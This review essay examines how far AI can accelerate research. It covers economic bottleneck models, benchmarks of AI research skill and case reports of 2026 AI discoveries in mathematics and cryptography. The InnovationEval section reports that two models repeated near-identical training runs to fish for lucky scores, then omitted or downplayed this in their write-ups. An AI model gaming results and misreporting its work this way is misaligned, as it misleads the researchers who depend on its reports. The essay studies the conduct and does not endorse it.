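Benjamin Jones, Charles Jones's co-author on the 2019 paper, examines research one field at a time in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his model, how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. He usually gives the bottlenecks the same strength as in the ten-task example, and assumes that two-thirds of a research budget pays for people and the rest for equipment, materials and buildings. The table shows how much faster research could go on the same budget if machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they do.

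| Tasks at which machines become infinitely good | Maximum speed of research compared with today |
|---|---|
| Half of what machines and other non-human inputs do now | 1.44 times |
| Everything machines and other non-human inputs do now | 2.25 times |
| All of that, plus 25% of human research tasks | 4 times |
| All of that, plus 50% of human research tasks | 9 times |
| All of that, plus 90% of human research tasks | 225 times |

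The numbers climb so steeply because a laboratory can move its budget to the tasks that remain, as people moved to the tenth task in the earlier example. A tenfold acceleration, which Benjamin Jones uses as the threshold for transformative AI, requires AI to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks, however intelligent it is. If AI takes over more tasks than that, it can be much less capable at each one and still reach the threshold. But even full automation makes research only 2.25 times as fast if machines already do half of all research tasks and take over the rest with only their present cost advantage over people.

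The last row of the table is too generous for most sciences, because it assumes that telescopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators also become infinitely productive. Benjamin Jones expects AI to achieve the most where thinking is nearly all of the work, as in pure mathematics and software design, and much less in drug development and particle physics, which depend on experiments. The famous open problems that AI systems solved in 2026 were in mathematics.

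He also describes a "double bottleneck". Even if some fields advance ten times as fast, slower ones hold back overall growth because the economy needs progress in many fields. The effect of a burst of AI progress may also shrink over time, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. But smaller accelerations would still matter a great deal. He calculates that raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would make living standards about 50 times today's after 150 years.

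His evidence for strong bottlenecks comes mainly from a study he co-wrote, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It estimated how much the weaker contributions to a project hold back the result, and the median field had roughly the value he uses. But the study varied the people working on the research, so applying its estimate to a mixture of people and AI requires another assumption. His informal evidence is more direct. A computer can do in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced nearly that fast.

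### Why the forecasts differ

Much of the disagreement is about how quickly machines will take over the last tasks. In the ten-task example, automating 90% of the work allows a gain of up to tenfold, 99% up to a hundredfold and 99.9% up to a thousandfold, even if nobody moves between tasks. The remaining human work holds growth back for a long time if each of these steps takes decades, but hardly matters if each takes months. At the historical rate of 1.7% a year, machines take about 40 years to take over half of the tasks that people still do, compared with about 17 years at the computer industry's rate of 4.2%.

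Recent AI progress may be much faster than either. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI completes with little supervision rose steeply over a few months in 2026. This is weak evidence of how soon machines will take over electrical repairs or clinical trials, because it comes from one company doing the kind of work current AI does best. But it does make the historical rate look like a doubtful forecast for AI research.

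Coey (2026) makes a related criticism of Jones and Tonetti in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. Their model rests on decades of data from before the recent advances in AI, and it treats as fixed some relationships that AI might change, such as how productively scientists build on earlier ideas. It also spreads innovation evenly over all tasks, although firms have a strong incentive to direct their inventors at whichever task is holding them back. Coey suggests adding a category of digital workers whose numbers grow with investment, since slow-growing human labour is what limits growth most in the model. Coey has not built this alternative and admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them. But the point about directed innovation is strong, because an expensive bottleneck gives firms a reason to pay for automation.

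The blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Charles Jones speak, goes further in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The blogger thinks weak links will still exist but people will no longer be among them, because robots will match a typical human worker at general labour by around 2030. The main evidence is the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete on a computer, which the blogger expects to carry over to physical work. The logic is sound if the robots arrive, but progress on computer tasks is weak evidence that they will arrive so soon.

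Compute may also limit AI research even after AI can do the thinking. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a company should run no copies of a digital researcher whose ideas are only as good as those of the best human researchers. Experiments already use up the available compute, so more ideas of the same quality would have to wait to be tested. "No copies" is probably too strong, because a company could replace its human researchers with digital ones using little compute. Chan and colleagues' figures imply that a thousand digital researchers would use about 0.005% of the tokens a leading company could generate in a day. But if experiments are the limit, a million more researchers of the same quality would not speed up research much. To do that, AI would have to choose better experiments or learn more from each one.

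The forecasts also depend on whether some research task will always need a person. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl assume that one will, at least for the next ten years or so. They divide science into generating questions, ideas and designs, and then testing them, and they expect AI to help most where data are plentiful. Where data are sparse, they think scientists will still need human judgement, in which they include weighing conflicting aims, guessing at causes and drawing analogies. But they also write that true general AI would have to match human judgement, so their assumption applies only to AI that is not yet general. Controlled experiments can test whether present systems have this judgement.

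### Limiting growth and being needed

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, people can hold back growth even if invention does not need them. Their examples of work that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, none of which is research. But in their model, ideas come from the same mix of goods and services as everything else, so a shortage of electricians slows discovery just as a shortage of scientists would.

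People can also be needed without limiting growth. In the simulation based on the computer industry, growth explodes even when people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Some tasks still need a person right up to the explosion, but their share shrinks too quickly to hold growth back. Growth can also have limits when no task needs a person. In Restrepo's model the limit is the growth of compute, and the blogger behind Bayesian Investor expects it to be something like energy. Waiting time can also limit growth, since a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years takes that long whether a person or a machine designed the drug.

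How income is divided would depend on which of these turns out to be true. If people permanently keep 3% of tasks in Jones and Tonetti's model, the machines' work becomes so plentiful that it earns almost nothing, and nearly all income eventually goes to human workers. In Restrepo's model, labour's share goes to zero instead, because compute can eventually do every bottleneck task. For human inventors to benefit, at least one of the remaining tasks would have to be part of research, such as choosing the question or checking the answer.

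## Controlled experiments: AI doing research alone and with people

Trials can show which parts of research still need a person if the organisers do some of the steps in advance and leave the rest to an AI system. In some trials the system only has to answer a set question, while in others it has to write a whole paper. AI systems generally do worse the more of the research they have to do.

### Calculations with one right answer

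In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of them, for under $3 each on average. The graders had at first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions they used contained mistakes.

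The problems were unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have remembered the answers, and this is strong evidence that it can do such calculations. But a physicist had already decided what was worth calculating and had stated the problem precisely enough to have a single answer. In the battery project, the equivalent would be working out the voltage of two materials that someone else had picked.

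Agents are also cheap to run on longer projects. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), where agents do physics research from start to finish, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting worked for an average of 1.7 hours and cost $27. GPT-6.1 Sol took about as long and cost $5. At those prices, whether physicists keep doing this work depends mostly on how good the agents' results are.

### Choosing experiments

When nobody knows the answer, a researcher has to decide what to try next. Choosing well matters a great deal in AI research because compute for experiments is limited.

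*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests AI systems' research taste, defined as skill in picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. The trial covers everything except picking the problem. It has eight tasks from AI development, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The system under test describes each experiment in words, and a second system, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports back. This means a model can't score higher by being a better programmer. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total, and a program scores the final result on data that the system under test has never seen.

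For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before starting. At least two of them attempted each task, with the same budgets and AI programmer, but without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn then measured the models against the best human attempt on each task.

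If the best expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the chip, while an average human attempt cost $9,123, mostly pay.

This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results, relative to the experts', has doubled about every 15 months since 2023, without a similar acceleration. The recent acceleration is therefore in how quickly models reach a good result.

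Part of this efficiency may come from needing fewer experiments to learn the same thing, since a researcher who can predict a result doesn't have to use chip time to get it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results. Models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that each experiment will score the same as the one before it and the highest accuracy that random variation allows.

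Contamination, where a model has already seen the answers in its training data, is a minor concern because Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks from scratch and have not released them. Having only eight tasks is a bigger concern. A model's efficiency often varies between tasks by a factor of ten or more, so a different eight could give a noticeably different figure. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but excluding that task from the whole comparison barely changes the model's result. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's score.

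### Judging which project is worth doing

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic's fellowship programme, comes closer to testing the step that TasteVal leaves out. It tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers felt sure of their judgement.

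Other researchers agreed with the preferred proposal an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the trial can hardly distinguish most models from chance. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

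The human standard is also less reliable than it looks. Researchers agreed only 53% of the time, not much better than chance, before the discussions and before Baig and colleagues discarded the doubtful cases. TASTE also scores a model on whether it shares the researchers' preferences, rather than on which proposal would have worked, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. The result is therefore good evidence that models don't yet share experts' judgement, but much weaker evidence that the models' judgement is worse.

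### Inventing a method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval leaves much more of the research to the AI. It tests whether an AI system can invent a training method as good as one that people invented. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) chose the human method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They tested two models that had never seen SDPO, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, and gave each 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Each model had to come up with an idea, write the code, run the experiments and improve on a strong existing method.

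Sol's method at first seemed to achieve 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. With similar training times, and excluding the part of the gain that came from outside the rules, the figure was 15%. Even that small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Owen (2026), in the full report of the same title, puts Fable 5's share at 2%.

The models' own write-ups gave a better impression than this. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would eventually produce a good score. If a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, the best of ten runs will score about 53. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing,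 and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye had to check every result by hand, which reduces the benefit of giving research to a machine.

By the time they finished, newer models had come out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. This should have made the task easier, but those models still didn't match the original. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the paper. These models therefore seem to struggle to implement good ideas as well as to come up with them.

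The trial used a single, demanding human invention. Owen and Bye compared the models with a finished paper, rather than with people who had the same 3,000 hours. Papers mostly report ideas that worked, and nobody knows how many human researchers would have found something as good as SDPO with that budget. The models fell far short of one successful invention, but the trial doesn't show how they compare with a typical human attempt.

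### Taking on a whole research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions and left almost all the remaining work to them. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The original papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed what the agents wrote. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions, and the reviewers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers. A second model, running in different software, failed in the same ways.

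*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study by two of its authors, describes what the team found in more than a hundred hours of reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that. When automated reviewers pointed out problems, many of which the human reviewers later raised too, the agents added caveats to their existing findings. Both agents stopped with hours left and over half of their budget for running AI models unspent, though their instructions encouraged them to spend it.

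Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The essay says its two authors already had a known position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study, so they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. Those collaborators still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or became stuck on early conclusions. But some of the evidence doesn't depend on taste, since an agent that stops early with half its money left has made a mistake by almost any standard.

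This study and InnovationEval used models from mid-2026, and later models are better. In November, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and graded the results by hand against the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. One organisation's tasks and standards can't represent all research, but the age of the models doesn't explain these failures.

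In the same month, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which extended its usual tests with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, one of these tasks was to design new tests for AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rates recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, and models from a year earlier "clearly below" it. Presumably a design can clear this bar without being good enough for METR's staff to use.

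METR measures AI progress on longer tasks by the time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. Newsroom America reports that it has doubled every four months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so part of Claude's climb from four minutes to twelve hours was easier than it looks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the estimates of human working time hardly change the speed of doubling. But the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a twelve-hour horizon might be anywhere from five to 28 hours. These doubts don't remove the trend, but they make it risky to infer from a twelve-hour horizon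 that a model can do whatever a researcher does in a day and a half.

In a separate assessment, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this mainly on an exercise in training a small language model quickly, which has a clear score. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic had the chance to edit the assessment's text before METR approved it.

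### Why a good experimenter may not invent anything

An AI system can choose experiments better than experts and still fail to invent a method. Differences between the models tested probably don't fully explain this. Opus 5.5, which did best at choosing experiments, is newer than the two models that failed at invention, but Fable 5.1 took part in both trials. On the seven TasteVal tasks it agreed to do, Fable 5.1 was an estimated 1.7 times as efficient as the best expert, though the uncertainty range includes equal efficiency. In the invention trial, it gave up on SDPO even though it had probably read about it.

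A better explanation is that TasteVal doesn't require invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by originality. Some adjusted a known recipe, others combined known components, and a few changed a component's structure, but none contained a new component. Neither did any of the roughly 1,600 experiments behind the most efficient attempts. The experts' submissions contained no new components either; 20% adjusted a recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% changed a component's structure. A system that knows almost the whole literature and tests combinations efficiently can do very well at such a task. In InnovationEval, by contrast, the starting point was already strong, and the models had to go beyond what they knew. A battery agent might be excellent at choosing which mixture of known salts to test next but never suggest a battery that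 needs no salt.

The models also depend on having a score to aim at. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four TasteVal tasks in which the scoring rule was hidden, as it often is in real research. Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the best expert's efficiency to about half of it, and the older Opus 4.5 lost a similar proportion. With four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had worked with the score visible. But the falls are consistent with the shadow evaluations, where agents had no score to indicate whether an idea was promising. The lack of a score doesn't explain the InnovationEval results, because those tasks had clear measures of success.

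Random variation may explain part of that failure, because a researcher who can't tell an improvement from luck will have difficulty building one discovery on another. The best experts in TasteVal first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. This did little harm in TasteVal, where Jaffe and Sherburn had designed the scoring to have little noise. In InnovationEval, where luck could produce apparent progress, the models exploited luck instead of guarding against it.

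Some of these weaknesses may come from how people set the systems up. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it began to write down predictions and decide in advance when to stop an experiment. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, although the true effect could be zero. The models' submissions are also getting more original. Structural changes to components were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol and have become more common since. The failures of 2026 systems are not evidence that a machine can't invent.

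### What a person adds to the machine

Even if AI systems did better research than people, a person working with one might still improve the result. Testing this requires comparing people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments of this kind in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

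Whether people and AI did better together than alone depended on which of them was stronger at the task. In one experiment on identifying birds in pictures, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People who are better than the AI at a task seem to be better at judging when to trust it and when to overrule it. Combinations of people and AI also did better at creating things than at making decisions, though few of the experiments involved creating anything.

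Those experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and most tested short decisions rather than research. If the pattern still holds, people would probably add most where they are stronger than the AI, currently in judging whether a result is real and whether a direction is worth pursuing. They would probably make results worse by overruling the AI on questions such as the physics calculations, where it is nearly always right.

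Newer trials have studied longer work, but most had no group in which the AI worked alone. In METR's randomised trial of early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20% longer when they could use AI tools. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* uses estimates from medicine, psychology and economics of how much results vary between trials, and finds that the data are compatible with both large slowdowns and large speed-ups. The tools have also changed almost completely since the METR trial.

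METR tried to repeat the trial later in 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR distrusts the new data. More and more programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do any tasks without AI. If those who expect the most from AI stay away, the trial will underestimate AI's effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably measure how long a task took when a programmer ran several agents at once.

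Researchers can avoid the first problem by giving everyone AI and varying which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

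The speed-up of 1.8 measures how much a better model helps, not how much the participants contributed. The same figure could result if Fable 5 would have got just as far alone, in which case they added nothing, or if it would have got stuck after an hour without them, in which case they added a great deal. The task also had a clear score, the running time, so it is the kind of work where machines need people least.

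TasteVal is a more direct comparison because its experts also worked with an AI, which did their programming. It compares a person directing an AI with one AI directing another, and the pair of AIs used less chip time. But Jaffe and Sherburn didn't let the experts consult Opus 5.5, so nobody knows whether an expert and Opus 5.5 together would have done better than either. An expert might have helped by only checking whether each improvement was larger than chance would produce, but might have slowed the model down by also picking the experiments.

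In the shadow evaluations, a researcher might have helped by checking on the agents for half an hour a day. That would probably be enough to notice that an agent was testing a good idea on bad data, or that it was about to stop with half its budget left. Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers saw the work only when it was finished, too late to intervene. A trial that gave the same question to an agent alone and to an agent with an occasional human adviser would measure how much the advice helps.

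Such a trial would also have to account for cost. For the price of one average expert attempt in TasteVal, a laboratory could pay for 32 attempts by Opus 5.5, so an expert who takes over the whole job would have to add more than 31 extra attempts would. With an automatic score, the laboratory can keep the best of the 32. Without one, someone has to read them all and judge which are good. Current models do this poorly because they tend to prefer their own work and overlook its main faults.

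## Case reports: who did what in the AI discoveries of 2026

A discovery involves choosing a problem, finding a method, running the search, checking the result and explaining it. The trials fixed some of these steps in advance, but in the best-known AI discoveries of 2026, people and machines divided the steps as they went along. Published accounts show roughly who did what. Five of the cases below are mathematical, so the table adds an older case, a drug that people had to test on patients.

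| Discovery | Problem | Method | Search | Check | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force | Posed by mathematicians, set by OpenAI staff | Begun by two mathematicians, completed by agents | About 10,000 agents, steered by staff | Lean, a proof-checking program | Outside mathematicians have begun |
| They can also break down without one | Posed by mathematicians | A strategy that experts expected to work | Two mathematicians with AI | Lean | The same two, in a rough paper |
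| The Riemann hypothesis is true | Posed by Riemann in 1859 | A mathematician's starting idea, then largely Claude's | One mathematician with Claude | Lean, run by many volunteers | Partial guides only |
| The HAWK signature scheme is weak | Set by a public review of the scheme | Claude and one researcher | Claude and one researcher | HAWK's designers withdrew it | Anthropic |
| The Fourier transform needs fewer steps than the standard method | A long-standing question | OpenAI's model | OpenAI's model | Lean, for the final result | Outside mathematicians have begun |
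| A new drug may help scarred lungs | A drug company | Software, with the company's scientists | Software and laboratory staff | Doctors and patients | The company and its doctors |

### Fluid flow with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a blowup. Real fluids can't do this because they consist of molecules, which the equations ignore. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

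OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a search that began on 1 September, after staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They set a new, unreleased model to work on all the prize problems still open. For Navier–Stokes, some groups of agents tried to prove that blowup can't happen and others that it can. Staff also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of these in roughly 50 hours, showing that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction, can blow up with no outside force.

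Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler proof and encouraged them to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful findings from each group and share them. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof 88 hours after the start. It showed that a fluid initially at rest can blow up under a smooth outside force. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language.

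The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. At Chan and colleagues' rate of 500,000 tokens for a researcher's daily work, that is 260,000 working days, or about a thousand years for one person. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites an outside estimate that a customer would have paid up to about $10 million, or $10,000 per researcher-year. Much of the work was probably duplicated, but no university could hire people for $10,000 a year.

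According to OpenAI, staff contributed no mathematics, but they decided when to give up on the other problems and which findings to pass on. The agents in the shadow evaluations, which worked alone, never changed course like this. A coordinating agent might well have also moved resources to a problem related to one just solved, since that is a fairly obvious step. But without a second run free of human direction, we can't tell whether the agents would have succeeded alone.

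They also built on a method for constructing blowups that Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) sketches the method in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa start with a smooth flow and, near the intended moment of blowup, add a fine-grained correction that makes the flow more violent but needs hardly any change to the outside force. Then they add an even finer correction, and so on without end.

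Suppose, to simplify, that each correction adds 1 to the top speed, while the extra forces are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The speed grows without limit, but the total extra force never exceeds 1. However, the prize problem requires a smooth force. If each correction is ten times finer than the last, each extra force is half as strong but varies over a tenth of the distance, so its rate of change from place to place grows fivefold. The extra forces have to shrink much faster than this for their sum to be smooth. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had produced a blowup in a version of the Euler equations, but only with a rough force.

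According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI relied heavily on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. So did Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, who were collaborating privately. In August 2026, with a great deal of help from AI, Buckmaster and Alpöge extended the method to smooth forces for the Euler equations. They published the result on 7 September, hours before OpenAI's announcement. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told the magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are the heroes of the story.

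Buckmaster says OpenAI began its search after word of his progress reached the company, and he has asked whether it learned from the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex. OpenAI agrees that the rumour it heard was about the pair, but says it realised this only later. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was public. At first it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that OpenAI later said an investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. No independent party has settled the matter.

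Whether the agents received a hint affects who gets credit for choosing the method. If OpenAI is right, its agents chose a little-used approach from the published literature, which they could read in a stored copy of the internet, and supplied the missing step. That would show impressive research judgement. If they did receive a hint, people had already chosen the method. In both cases, the approach came from two people who, according to Quanta Magazine, were outliers in their field because they did not rely on computers.

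### Fluid flow without an outside force

OpenAI's result settled the prize problem as the Clay Institute had worded it, but people mostly use "the Navier–Stokes problem" to mean the case where no outside force acts on the fluid. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that such a fluid can also blow up, again with a version in Lean.

*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes the strategy as one of the expected paths to the result. A computer first builds an approximate solution that repeats the same pattern on smaller and smaller scales as the blowup approaches. The next step is to prove that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one. Thomas Hou and Guo Luo took a similar approach to the Euler equations in a cylinder in 2013, simulating a blowup and then accounting for every possible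 error in the simulation.

So experts knew the approach, and the hard part was carrying it out. Tao mentions "heavy AI usage", which leaves open how much of the work the two mathematicians did themselves. Their earlier project gives some idea of what the models added. Buckmaster recalls that progress was slow for most of a year, and then they got their results for smooth forces within about a month. Better models probably explain much of the acceleration, though the pair were also building on the work they had done that year.

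The models were much worse at writing up the proofs. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read, and the two spent weeks trying to make it readable. Tao considers the paper on Navier–Stokes without a force readable in a technical sense and its strategy broadly clear. But he thinks the paper still needs a professional write-up.

### The Riemann hypothesis

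Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, at a known average rate. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, implies that the actual count of primes never strays far from what that rate predicts. The precise statement is about the zeta function, which encodes the primes. It says that all the "non-trivial" points where this function equals zero lie on one particular line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

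Anthropic's models worked on the hypothesis at least twice in 2026, with very different people in charge. In the first attempt, reported by the company in August, an employee with no training as a mathematician told an unreleased Claude model to make a serious attempt at it and let the model choose the mathematical approach. Claude generated more than 600 starting ideas, coordinated about 60 subordinate agents and wrote some 31 million tokens of mathematics. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it did prove that more than 66% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of about 42%.

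People did more of the later steps. Anthropic says that Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings. It took two specialists, Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman, to work out what was new and how it related to earlier research. Another employee produced the Lean version with Claude. The paper lists Claude as its author, credits Jarred Sumner, an amateur, with posing the problem and guiding the investigation, and says that Furman and Alpöge take responsibility for communicating it.

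Alpöge, who had wanted to work on the hypothesis since his student days, led the second attempt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces parts of his announcement and dates the work from 6 October, when OpenAI published a related argument, to 16 November. Alpöge had seen how two different ideas worked together in a simplified problem, and he steered Claude towards a setting where the same combination might prove the hypothesis itself. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", using mathematics in which he is not an expert.

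Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* observes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI. That may be right, but the two attempts don't prove it, because by the second attempt OpenAI's argument had appeared and Anthropic may have had a stronger model. The main evidence for Alpöge's contribution is his own account. He works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but otherwise had little reason to exaggerate Claude's share of the work.

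He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code with no paper. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code proves the hypothesis as mathematicians state it. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted it. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he separately checked all 175,187 files at the University of Waterloo with Claude's help. So an AI system also did part of the checking, although the verdict came from programs that only apply the rules of logic.

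Explaining the proof is taking longer. Alpöge says written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person". Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft guide to the proof with three AI systems. It reduces the central step to thirteen assumptions and does not prove any of them outright. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

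AI may be able to explain proofs too. Companies have aimed their systems at producing proofs, and nobody has run 10,000 agents for 88 hours to make one readable. In *Will AI kill off the mathematician?*, Ball (2026) thinks that explaining AI's proofs and putting them in context will be the human skills most in demand for now, but doesn't predict how long that will last.

### A weak signature and a faster transform

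A digital signature lets the recipient of a message confirm who sent it. Quantum computers may one day be able to forge the signatures now in use, and HAWK was a candidate for a new American standard for signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic describes how its Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers usually measure strength in powers of two, so halving it does far more than halve the attacker's work. A key that should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take only 2⁶⁴. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

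HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. They had more reason than anyone to find a mistake in the attack, so their withdrawal is strong evidence that it works. Unlike the other cases, this one also provides a fair measure of what people could do, because experts had already spent two years reviewing HAWK to find attacks. The case doesn't show how much the one researcher mattered, or how many other schemes Claude might have attacked without success.

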